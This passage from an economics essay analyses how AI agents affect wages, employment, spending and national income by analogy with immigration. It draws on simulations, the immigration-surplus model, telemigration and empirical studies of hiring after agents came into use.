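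Agents also weaken a person's position in wage bargaining. The native in the example earned $30, halfway between the $20 they could get elsewhere and the $40 of output the firm would lose without a worker. If the firm can rent an equally good agent for $25, it will pay the person at most $25, and an equal split gives them $22.50. If the agent costs $15, the firm will not match the $20 they could get elsewhere, so it will not hire them.

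Companies that sell AI agents may also have market power. A provider with few competitors could charge almost as much for an agent as a person earns, which would keep human wages up but leave employers little extra profit to expand with.

### A simulated job market with AI applicants

In Fofanah's October 2026 simulation, AI systems compete with 300 people for posts at 25 firms, each of which starts with eight posts. People take time to find openings, while each unplaced AI system applies to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose a person over an AI system if the costs are equal. They dismiss a person if replacing them with an AI system would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. They add posts they expect to be profitable, but must cut their prices to sell more.

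The table shows averages from 30 runs, compared with the same runs without AI. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's sales grow when it cuts its price by 1 percent.

| AI cost as share of human wage | Demand elasticity | Posts with AI | Fewer people employed | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 | 291 | 21.6 | 7.2 points |
| 70% | 2 | 312 | 12.2 | 4.1 points |
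| 70% | 4 | 349 | 2.2 | 0.7 points |
| 70% | 8 | 367 | 0.8 | 0.3 points |
| 80% | 2 | 297 | 20.9 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 2 | 290 | 22.4 | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 2 | 277 | 27.7 | 9.2 points |

AI systems end up with about a third of the jobs whatever the elasticity of demand. Most of those jobs are new if customers respond strongly to lower prices, but if the response is weak, firms add few jobs and AI systems take more of the existing ones. If firms cannot add jobs at all, unemployment rises by 23.7 percentage points.

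Unemployment rises most when AI systems cost as much as people, even though no firm dismisses anyone in that case. The rise comes entirely from new hiring, where AI applicants are always available, accept any pay and never fail the screening that wrongly rejects some people. Even when Fofanah limited each AI system to one application per period, unemployment rose by 8.5 percentage points.

With AI costing 70 percent of the human wage, Fofanah estimated the effect of dismissals by making them so expensive that firms made none. Reduced hiring accounted for 5.0 of the 12.2 lost jobs, and dismissals for the other 7.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94 percent of them later found work. But the dismissed workers had to compete for openings with everyone else and with the AI systems, so some of the harm fell on people who had never lost a job. Unemployment was 8.3 points higher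 when AI arrived, 2.9 by the middle of the run, and 4.5 at the end.

Fofanah presents the results as a mechanism, not as a forecast for any real market. Before AI arrives, the simulated economy already has only about 250 posts for 300 people and an unemployment rate of about 28 percent. Wages are also fixed, so unemployed people cannot compete by accepting less. If wages could fall, more people would probably keep their jobs, at lower pay. Because employers have another way to get the work done, workers lose jobs in the simulation and lose pay under Zhu's ceiling.

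The reassuring results at high elasticities may also not apply to a whole economy. A single firm can double its sales with a small price cut by taking customers from its rivals, but firms cannot all do this at once. In the simulation, each firm has its own customers, so all 25 can expand together. The relevant figure for a real industry is how much total sales rise when every firm cuts its price, which is usually much less than the rise for one firm cutting its price alone.

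## Who receives and spends what AI agents earn, and in which country

Migrants rent flats, buy groceries and get haircuts mostly in the town where they work, so their wages help to pay other people there. An AI agent earns money for its owner, who may live on another continent. Where that money goes affects how much work is left for local people and whether the country as a whole gets richer.

### What migrants' spending does to wages

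Dustmann and Schönberg work out the effect of this spending for a closed economy, which sells all its output domestically. The newcomers' work lowers real wages (what wages can buy), because firms have to cut prices to sell the extra output and investment doesn't keep up with the larger workforce, but the newcomers' spending raises real wages, because firms need more workers to meet the extra demand. Real wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

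Suppose capital receives a third of income, investors supply it at a constant price, and sales rise by 2 percent when the product's price falls by 1 percent. In Dustmann and Schönberg's formula, a 10 percent inflow of workers who spend nothing lowers the real wage by 2 percent. If their spending raises demand by 10 percent, the wage does not change. If they send half their pay home and demand rises by only 5 percent, the wage falls by 1 percent. If capital is harder to obtain, so that its price rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in supply (a λ of 1), demand would have to rise by 30 percent to restore the wage.

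The spending effect disappears in a small open economy, where firms can already sell all they make at the world price. In real countries it disappears only partly, because some services, such as haircuts, can't be exported.

Studies suggest that immigration can lower prices through immigrants' work or raise them through their spending, depending on which effect is larger. Patricia Cortes found that immigration to American cities lowered the price of services that many immigrants provide, such as babysitting, gardening and dry-cleaning. In Turkey, consumer prices rose more in the regions that received more Syrian refugees, which suggests that the refugees' spending affected prices more than their work did. In Israel, prices fell in cities that received many immigrants from the former Soviet Union, which Saul Lach attributed to the newcomers shopping around more than other customers did. AI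 agents that compare prices for their users might have a similar effect, even though they buy nothing for themselves.

### Refugees who spent without working

Migrants usually start working and spending at about the same time, so researchers can seldom separate the effects of their work from the effects of their spending. Germany was an exception in 2015 and 2016, when 1.3 million people applied for asylum. The government decided where they lived and barred them from working for at least the first three months.

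Berbée, Brücker and colleagues (2022), in *The Labor Demand Effects of Refugee Immigration*, compared districts that received many of these asylum seekers with districts that received few. Because officials had often sent people wherever there was room, which tended to be in rural areas with high unemployment, the researchers used official quotas and the location of empty military bases to predict how many each district would receive. Each new asylum seeker added 0.42 local jobs. All the growth was in services for local customers, especially public administration and temporary agency work. Unemployment fell and wages hardly changed.

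Auer and Götz (2024), in *Refugee migration, labor demand and local employment*, found a somewhat smaller effect of almost 300 jobs for every 1,000 asylum seekers in a district.

Much of this demand came from the state. Public spending was between €10,000 and €15,000 a year for each asylum seeker, and benefits made up less than half of it. The rest paid for services such as security guards, translators and case workers. One job was created for every 2.4 asylum seekers, so the state spent roughly €24,000 to €36,000 a year per job, close to the cost of hiring someone directly. The German results are therefore good evidence that spending on local services creates local jobs, but weaker evidence about what migrants do with their own wages.

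The effect also faded to about 20 percent of its initial size after two years, which Berbée and colleagues attribute to refugees finding work and moving away. *The Dynamic Impact of Refugee Immigration on Native Workers* (2025) reports that in the following years, existing workers in districts with larger inflows were more likely to have full-time jobs, at first because refugees needed services and later because of the refugees' own work.

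The Czech commuters in the German border region were close to the opposite case. They worked in Germany but lived in Czechia, where they presumably spent most of their pay, and native employment fell by almost one job for each commuter. The two groups differ in too many other ways for a comparison of the results to isolate the effect of spending. Still, an agent rented from a foreign company has more in common with the commuters. Berbée and colleagues assume in their model that migrants who receive neither wages nor benefits add nothing to demand, and an agent receives neither.

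### Where an agent's earnings go

Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who cost $50,000 a year with an agent that costs $10,000. The AI company receives the $10,000, spends part of it on chips, electricity and staff, and keeps the rest. The other $40,000 is extra profit for the firm until its rivals rent agents too and competition lowers prices by the same amount. The clerk then has less to spend, and customers have $40,000 more to spend on other things. Total spending may not fall, but different people do the spending, and they may buy different things in different places.

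Competition among AI companies also affects who gains from AI agents. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the technology giants face some competition in the general-purpose models behind agents, but warns of significant risks to competition in AI markets as a whole.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that users will receive most of the value, because cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But this limit may be loose, since customers were willing to pay nearly 22 times as much for the better model.

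If income moves from clerks to shareholders, the difference in what they buy may not reduce demand for local labour. In German data that Berbée and colleagues use, households with less than €1,300 a month spend 63 percent of their budget on goods and services that have to be produced locally, compared with 52 percent for households with more than €5,000. But housing explains the whole difference, and an existing flat employs hardly anyone. Excluding housing, the poorer households spend about 14 percent on local services and the richer ones about 21 percent. How much of their new income shareholders save may matter more, but the model leaves this out.

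Savings can return to the economy as investment, a good deal of which now goes into data centres. Building a data centre employs local construction workers and electricians, but running one takes few staff. Much of the money is spent on chips and other equipment made by workers in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere. Little of this work would suit clerks displaced by AI agents.

Part of the spending also reflects higher prices. According to *AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, the price of information-processing equipment has been rising faster than at any time since 1959. In *Economic Outlook*, Levanon expects the building boom to intensify, but also describes a period of solid consumer spending and barely positive job growth. One would expect this pattern if the boom employs few people, although other factors were also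 holding back hiring.

### The immigration surplus, with migrants and with agents

*The Economic Benefits from Immigration* (Borjas, 1995) measures existing residents' total gain from immigration as the immigration surplus, which is the increase in national income left after paying the newcomers.

Suppose 100 workers earn $20 an hour and capital is fixed. When 20 migrants arrive, the first adds $20 an hour to output and the last adds $18, so together they add about $380. Everyone's wage falls to $18, so the migrants receive $360. The remaining $20 is the surplus. On a graph of the wage against the number of workers, it is a triangle 20 workers wide and $2 high, with an area of ½ × 20 × $2.

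The surplus is much smaller than the transfer from existing workers to the owners of capital. The workers lose $2 each, or $200 in total, and the owners gain $220. The table shows the same calculation for 20 agents that do the same work, rent for $18 an hour and cost $5 an hour to run.

| Dollars per hour | Migrants | Agents owned abroad | Agents owned at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing workers | −200 | −200 | −200 |
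| Owners of other capital | +220 | +220 | +220 |
| Resident owners of agents | 0 | 0 | +260 |
| All existing residents | +20 | +20 | +280 |
| Pay that migrants can spend locally | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Fees paid abroad | 0 | 360 | 0 |

The country gains 14 times as much if its residents own the agents as it does if foreigners own them, before subtracting the cost of developing the agents. The workers lose $200 in every case, unless they own shares in the agents or the government taxes the owners and gives the workers the money. Existing residents gain the same $20 from foreign-owned agents as from migrants, but local shops and landlords miss out on up to $360 that migrants might have spent.

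Borjas calculated that immigrants, who were then just under 10 percent of American workers, produced a surplus of about 0.1 percent of GDP, or $7 billion a year. Native workers lost 1.9 percent of GDP and owners of capital gained 2.0 percent. In later testimony to the US Senate, Borjas (2016) put the surplus at less than 0.3 percent of GDP, or around $50 billion.

The surplus grows roughly with the square of the inflow, so it could be much larger with agents. If agents doubled the workforce while other capital stayed fixed, and labour received 70 percent of income, existing residents' income would rise by 5.6 percent if foreigners owned the agents. If residents owned them, it would rise by 62 percent, minus the cost of running the agents. Wages would fall by 19 percent in both cases.

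If migrants don't lower wages, there is no surplus, because the migrants receive everything they add to output. This happens, for example, when they bring enough capital to keep wages steady. In this model, therefore, foreign-owned agents cannot both leave wages unchanged and enrich the country through cheaper labour. The country could gain without a fall in wages if the agents also brought new ideas that raised everyone's productivity.

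The calculation relies on existing residents owning all the other capital, which the National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) also assumes. Many countries have a lot of foreign-owned businesses. If foreigners owned a tenth of the capital in the example, $22 of the owners' gain would go abroad, and existing residents would lose $2 overall.

Trade can also turn the surplus into a loss. Trefler (1998), in *Immigrants and Natives in General Equilibrium Trade Models*, considers a country that uses only labour and makes a single good for export. Immigration increases output of that good, which lowers its price relative to imports, so existing workers can afford fewer imports. A country that depends on exporting accounting or software services could face the same problem if agents greatly increased its output.

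A foreign AI supplier with market power can take still more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton model a monopolist that charges each firm one fee for access and another for use. High fees can leave the importing country worse off than it was without AI. Firms rent the AI anyway, because each considers only its own costs, not the fall in wages or the money leaving the country. Displaced workers limit how much the supplier can charge, because they accept lower pay and a firm that finds the AI too expensive can hire them back. If the government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other.

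In their analysis, domestic ownership also has a drawback for displaced workers. When the profits stay in the country, people spend some of them on local services, which become more expensive. A displaced worker then faces a higher cost of living on a lower wage.

### Which country an agent comes from

An AI agent's developer, owner and servers may be in three different countries. The servers' location largely determines who builds the data centre and supplies the electricity. The owner's location affects where the profits go, and the developer's location affects where engineers earn their salaries.

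The money an AI agent earns may not go to the country where its model was developed or the country where it runs. An Australian firm that downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own computers may pay the developer nothing. If it rents an American model that runs in a Sydney data centre, it pays a monthly fee to an American company. The firm might therefore send less money abroad by using the Chinese model.

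Australia mostly buys its AI from abroad. In *The Invisible Migrants Reshaping Australian Work*, the psychologist Joel Pearson (2026) treats this as an immigration issue and asks why politicians who want fewer foreign workers have no policy on "AI immigrants". He describes a 24-year-old medical receptionist in Sydney who was asked to help set up the automated phone and email system that replaced her and three colleagues. He argues that her salary had paid for rent and groceries in Australia, whereas the subscription that replaced it goes to a foreign technology company. On a large scale, he expects this to become a "structural current-account drain".

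Pearson is right that money goes abroad but probably exaggerates how much. If a service costing A$6,000 a year replaces a salary of A$60,000, only the A$6,000 goes abroad. The other A$54,000 stays with the clinic or its patients, at least if the clinic's owners are Australian. The amount going abroad approaches the full salary only when the supplier can charge nearly as much as a person costs.

The money that leaves eventually returns to the Australian economy, because whoever ends up with the Australian dollars can use them only to buy Australian exports or assets. If more people want to sell the currency than buy it, its value falls and exports become cheaper for foreigners. This could create jobs in mining or farming, but these would be little help to a receptionist in Sydney.

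Pearson proposes a levy on AI subscriptions to pay for retraining. A 10 percent levy on a subscription of A$6,000 would raise A$600 for each A$60,000 salary lost, which is too little to retrain anybody. It would raise even less if agents became cheaper. Australia would do better to tax the A$54,000 that the employer saves, wherever it ends up, than the A$6,000 that leaves the country.

### Remittances, telemigrants and imports

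Renting a foreign AI agent has the same effect on spending in the country that rents it as employing a migrant who sends all their wages home. Real migrants send home only part of their wages because they have to pay for food and housing. They also pay taxes and use schools and hospitals, which agents don't. In the 1990s, estimates of immigrants' net effect on American public finances ranged from a gain of $27 billion a year to a loss of more than $40 billion, and Borjas distrusted all of them.

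Trade statisticians would class the agent's fee as an import of services, which makes the agent's work closer to offshoring. Nelson (2019) reports that the economist Richard Baldwin used the terms "telemigrants" and "white-collar robots" to describe the future of office work. Social Europe's *Globalisation, telemigrants and working conditions* explains that a telemigrant lives in one country and works for a company in another. Telemigrants, like AI agents, compete for local jobs but don't spend money in the local economy.

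The feared surge in telemigration had largely not happened when Social Europe's article appeared. American firms had mostly responded to better communications by hiring remote workers and freelancers within the United States. *Telemigration and Development* also predicts modest numbers, but acknowledges that small changes in trade barriers can have only small effects in its standard trade model. AI agents avoid some obstacles that may have held telemigrants back, such as time zones and the difficulty of recruiting abroad.

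That study counts telemigrants by dividing the value of traded services by the average wage. The same method would badly undercount agents. If a country's firms pay $1 billion a year for agents and the average wage is $50,000, the method gives 20,000 workers. But if each agent costs $5,000 a year and does one person's work, the agents do the work of 200,000 people. Cheap agents could therefore displace many people while adding little to the measured value of trade.

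Agents may also replace telemigrants. LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) reports that some firms are hiring fewer offshore developers and using AI instead. It cites Lexi Reese for the claim that this is cheaper, but she runs a company that sells software for monitoring AI, so she has an interest in the trend. When an American firm replaces a programmer in India with an American agent, no American loses a job, and the United States produces a service it used to import. India loses the export income and the programmer's local spending.

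In *Virtual migration*, Frey (2025) hopes that generative AI and remote-work platforms will help people in poorer countries sell services to richer ones. Whether they do may depend on how independently the AI works. According to an IESE Business School summary of their research, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs find that when AI can complete long tasks alone, the most knowledgeable workers use it as an agent and the least knowledgeable may be replaced. Frey's hope therefore seems more plausible for AI that assists workers than for AI agents.

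### How far AI resembles the China shock

In an excerpt published by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, Autor contrasts imports that hurt American firms with AI that can help them. The contrast holds for finished goods such as shoes, but firms also bought Chinese parts and materials. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, believes that cheap inputs from China made American manufacturers more productive and raised their real output by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024. He expects similar gains from AI. An AI subscription looks more like an imported part than an imported shoe. But 50 percent over 23 years is only 1.8 percent a year, and Chinese parts can't have been the only cause. Higher output also did not protect factory workers, who lost millions of jobs over much of that period.

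The Economic Innovation Group asks instead which workers were exposed. It counts workers as highly exposed to China if Chinese imports in their industry grew by at least 15 percent of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. It measures exposure to AI by the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast. The table uses its broadest AI group, people in occupations where at least half the tasks meet that standard.

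| American workers | Highly exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| High-school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, relative to the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

The think tank concludes that AI is likely to do less damage than competition from Chinese imports did. Among workers in industries exposed to that competition, the lowest-paid third lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Well-paid workers, the group AI mostly affects, left early for other firms and industries.

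The weakest step in the argument is the inference that education will protect workers from AI agents because it protected them from imports. An engineer at a toy company could escape Chinese competition by moving to an industry that China had not entered, because the engineer's skills were still scarce. An accountant who leaves a firm that uses agents will find the same agents at the next one, so education may not protect workers when the competition is for the skill itself.

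The argument from geography is stronger. When a factory closed, its workers spent less in nearby shops, which then cut jobs as well, and national interest rates could do little for one town. AI's effects should be spread more evenly, so fewer places would suffer such a collapse. The think tank also doubts that agents could replace millions of workers quickly, because data centres take time to build. If agents did, it expects that central banks could offset the lost spending, since the whole country would need lower interest rates at once. Lower rates would support jobs in shops and construction, but would also make it cheaper to build more data centres.

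## What has been measured where AI agents are in use

Researchers who study AI at work usually compare more exposed firms, workers or regions with less exposed ones. Their results are therefore partial effects, which leave out anything AI does to both groups. Most studies also cover AI in general rather than agents in particular, because agents came into heavy use only in late 2025.

### Job advertisements at firms exposed to agents

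Until November 2026, evidence on agents and jobs came mainly from companies that sell agents, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) were the first to cover many employers and many AI models, in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. Because companies rarely disclose how much work they give to agents, Borri and colleagues inferred each firm's exposure from its share price.

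The researchers first measured how fast the use of agents grew each week. Their data came from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted the tokens in responses that ended with the model calling on other software, for example to run code or search a database. They then estimated how each company's shares moved when this number grew faster:

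Weekly return = constant + β · growth in agent use + γ · return on the whole market + other influences

Returns are measured above the interest rate on safe assets. A firm's exposure is β, estimated from 26 weeks of data at a time. A high β means that the firm's shares tended to do better than the market would predict in weeks when agent use grew quickly. Investors might expect such a firm to cut its costs, sell more or supply the technology, so β is not a measure of what they expect to happen to its staff. But β is somewhat related to agent use. Firms whose β was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average firm and one more exposed than five in six) were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their financial reports over the next six months. On average, 5.5 percent of firms did.

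Finally, the researchers matched these exposures with 34.8 million online job advertisements from 1,784 American public companies and their subsidiaries. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure predicted 2.11 percent lower growth in advertisements over six months and 3.20 percent over nine. Exposure to AI in general did not predict lower growth once the researchers controlled for exposure to agents.

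Companies whose share prices moved with agent use might already have been planning to hire less. To address this, Borri and colleagues compared job advertisements before and after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its coding agent. They fixed each firm's exposure just before the release, so later movements in share prices could not affect it. Agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 53.9 percent in April 2026. Exposure had no clear relationship with advertisements in any month from January 2024 until the release. Afterwards, firms with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73 percent lower growth in advertisements over six months and 4.33 percent lower growth over nine.

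Over the nine months after the release, job advertisements grew by about 7 percent at the least exposed quarter of firms and fell by about 1 percent at the most exposed quarter. This difference is a partial effect. Agents may have reduced hiring at the exposed firms, but some of the difference could also come from customers who moved to other firms. The study leaves out private companies and public employers. It also counts advertisements rather than jobs, and a firm may advertise less because it is losing fewer staff.

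The falls came in less senior work. With exposure to AI in general held constant, advertisements for non-senior jobs grew 4.54 percent less over six months, while those for senior jobs barely changed. The estimate was 4.87 percent for jobs requiring less than six years' experience, and indistinguishable from zero for jobs requiring more. Advertisements with junior titles fell by 5 percent and all others by 3.7 percent, but the difference could be due to chance, so beginners were not clearly worse off than everyone else. People in the middle of their careers seem to have faced weaker demand too.

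Some of the results are hard to explain if agents were simply taking over tasks. The estimated fall in job advertisements was small among technology and telecommunications companies and largest in health care, at 6.71 percent. Advertisements for production and transport jobs also fell, by an estimated 2.8 percent, although agents cannot do physical work such as driving a lorry. Firms that save on office work may cut back on hiring generally, or the share prices may reflect some other difference between the companies. Three widely used scores of how far AI can do each occupation's tasks did not reliably predict which firms would advertise less.

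Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised pay. After six months it was 0.6 percent higher at firms with one-standard-deviation higher exposure, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But their average covered all advertisements that gave a salary, and exposed firms were advertising relatively fewer non-senior jobs, which usually pay less. As in the German border region, this change in the mix of jobs could hide a fall in pay for a given job.

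### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records measure employment more directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much time a language model could save on their tasks.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These figures show how employment changed overall, but they don't measure AI's total effect, because nobody knows how employment would have grown without it.

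Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The study's estimate of this gap a year earlier was 15 percent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

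The 19 percent is a partial effect, and it would overstate job losses if some young people had found work elsewhere. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten graduates take jobs in the other occupations instead of the exposed ones, the numbers become 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed occupations is then 18 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, but employment rose in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so young people probably lost ground overall.

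Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, and young workers left these jobs at a lower rate. This resembles the adjustment near the Czech border, where native employment fell mostly because fewer natives started work in the region.

Agents can explain only a small part of the gap. It was already 15 percent in July 2025, when agents accounted for less than a tenth of the tokens on OpenRouter. If AI caused most of the gap, it must have done so through chatbots and other tools that people used before agents became common, or through employers' expectations of what AI would soon do.

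How people use AI seems to matter for employment. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent relative to other occupations. Where working together was more common, employment of people aged 41 to 49 was about 2 percent higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call working together complementary use. The term describes how people work with Claude but does not establish that AI raises their wages. Base pay changed little by exposure or age, although among people who stayed with the same employer it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in highly exposed occupations.

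### What else could have hurt young workers

Critics of the first version, published in August 2025, offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok has argued that the United States has a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, where firms recruit and dismiss few people, which is hardest on those who don't yet have a job.

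The August 2026 version tests several of these explanations. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell below that in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between occupations. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
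|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, and leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. The interest-rate measure is imperfect, though, because it is based mostly on how earlier rate changes affected goods-producing industries. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles, found a much larger role for remote work.

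Adjusting for education matters more. It cuts the gap by half or more, and neither estimate in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. One explanation is that recent graduates had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot separate the two explanations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

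Trends before ChatGPT are a further difficulty. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the two groups were back to their earlier relative positions, but the decline continued for more than three years. This makes a temporary boom unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it does not rule out other lasting changes.

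The gap is also much smaller in a large census survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's clients include too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent the whole economy. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points, so the evidence is better for office industries than for the economy as a whole. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

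### Danish workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots

Measures of exposure are based on what AI could do in a job, but an exposed firm may not use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured actual use in Denmark by surveying workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers of 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces to official records of monthly pay and hours. They compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

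By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said the tools saved them a lot of time, and in occupations where employers can set pay freely.

Eight percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output, and the share was 17 percent where employers promoted its use. Users were also more likely to have moved into a different occupation, often office support or IT support. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to affect the average. Chatbots may not have caused the whole gain, because people about to change jobs for better pay may also be more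 likely to try new tools.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use saw no larger a fall than others, and they neither hired fewer people nor dismissed more. This counts against the simplest explanation of the American figures, that employers stopped hiring beginners because their own chatbots could do the work.

The comparison still measures only a partial effect, because a fall in the going wage for accountants would have hurt users and non-users equally. In the comparison workplaces, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had still used one at work and 7 percent did so daily. This would make the two groups of workplaces more alike and hide part of any effect.

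The Danish data also end before agents were widely used, so they are strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weak evidence about agents. An agent can finish a task without its user, whereas a chatbot that drafts an email leaves the user in charge of the task.

### Why regions can lose while the country gains

Researchers who study migration by comparing regions assume that changes common to every region have little to do with the migrants in one of them. This assumption is harder to make for AI, because firms everywhere can adopt it and some of its effects spread nationwide.

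Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure AI's local and national effects. She studied American commuting zones between 2010 and 2021, so her results concern older technologies, such as machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving vehicles for warehouses. She estimated each zone's adoption of AI from its mix of industries and how many firms in each industry used the technology. To separate AI's effects from those of local booms, she predicted adoption from each zone's industries in 1990 and AI use in the European Union.

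In a zone at the 75th percentile of AI adoption, the share of people in work fell by 1.25 percentage points more, and the average wage by 3 percent more, than in a zone at the 25th percentile. Most of the loss was in manufacturing, in low-skill services and among middle-skill workers.

These estimates are relative, so the country as a whole may still have gained. Suppose that AI removes 2 percent of jobs in a region that adopts it, while lower prices and higher incomes create 3 percent more jobs in every region. The adopting region gains 1 percent and a region without AI gains 3 percent. Comparing the two regions gives a 2 percent loss, although both have more jobs than before. If lower prices and higher incomes created only 0.5 percent more jobs everywhere, the adopting region would lose 1.5 percent, but the comparison would give the same 2 percent loss.

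To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model of trading regions and set it up to reproduce the local results exactly. In this model, if one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the national share of people in work changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, and wages change by between −0.8 and +1.0 percent. Whether they rise or fall depends on how much AI reduces costs. With savings of 27 percent, employment rises by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99 percent. When savings are small, firms replace workers but lower their prices only slightly, so customers buy little more and firms create few new jobs. Similarly, in the simulated job market with AI applicants, unemployment rose most when AI cost as much as people.

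These national effects come from the model, and nobody has observed them. In the same calculations, national output rises by 2.3 to 5.5 percent, which seems far too much for one extra adopter in a thousand firms. The ranges are therefore more useful for showing that the sign of the effects is uncertain than for estimating their size.

### Higher output per person and the wage

Experiments often find that AI makes people more productive. Tawil describes a randomised trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI did as well as teams without it on real product-development problems. Humlum and Vestergaard cite trials in which people with less expertise gained the most. In their own survey, 19 percent of users in the best-supported Danish workplaces said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, and workers whose employers encouraged use also reported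 better quality and more creativity. Eighty-five percent of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why their recorded hours did not fall.

Output per worker is an average, while pay depends on how much one more worker would add, so higher output per worker doesn't show that AI complements these workers. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to watch them. If the shop serves as many customers as before, output per worker has quadrupled. A second attendant would add almost nothing, so the shop has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one, and three cashiers need new jobs.

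The one-sector model gives the same warning. If 100 agents join 100 workers and capital stays fixed, output per person rises whether agents are substitutes or complements:

| Elasticity of substitution between people and agents | Output per person | Human wage |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | +59% | −21% |
| σ = 2 | +152% | +26% |

Official productivity figures measure output per hour of human work, so they would improve in both cases. The improvement alone could not show whether wages had risen.

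A similar problem arises with jobs. If AI doubles what each worker in an industry produces, the industry keeps the same number of workers only if it sells twice as much. If it sells only 50 percent more, it needs a quarter fewer workers.

Workers replaced by a machine may be worse off even when their industry grows. The power loom eventually led to more jobs in textiles, but Tawil notes that the wages and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply. In such a case, a trial inside one company would measure the higher output per person but not what happened to the weavers.

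### What it would take to estimate σ

The studies of hiring and pay described above do not estimate σ between agents and people, because they do not relate employers' choices to the price of AI. Economists have begun to study how individual firms substitute AI for labour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one such paper, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026).

In principle, the calculation is simple:

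σ = percentage rise in agent work relative to human work ÷ percentage fall in the price of agents relative to wages

If agents become 1 percent cheaper relative to human workers, and firms then use 2 percent more agent work per hour of human work, σ is 2. For large changes, the calculation uses logarithms instead of percentages.

The available figures allow a crude estimate of σ. OpenRouter handled about 204 times as many agent tokens in September 2026 as a year earlier, and Epoch AI has estimated that the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year. If tokens measured work, and if wages and human work had not changed, σ would be the logarithm of 204 divided by the logarithm of 13, or about 2.1. That is below the threshold of 3, so more agents would raise wages even before capital adjusted.

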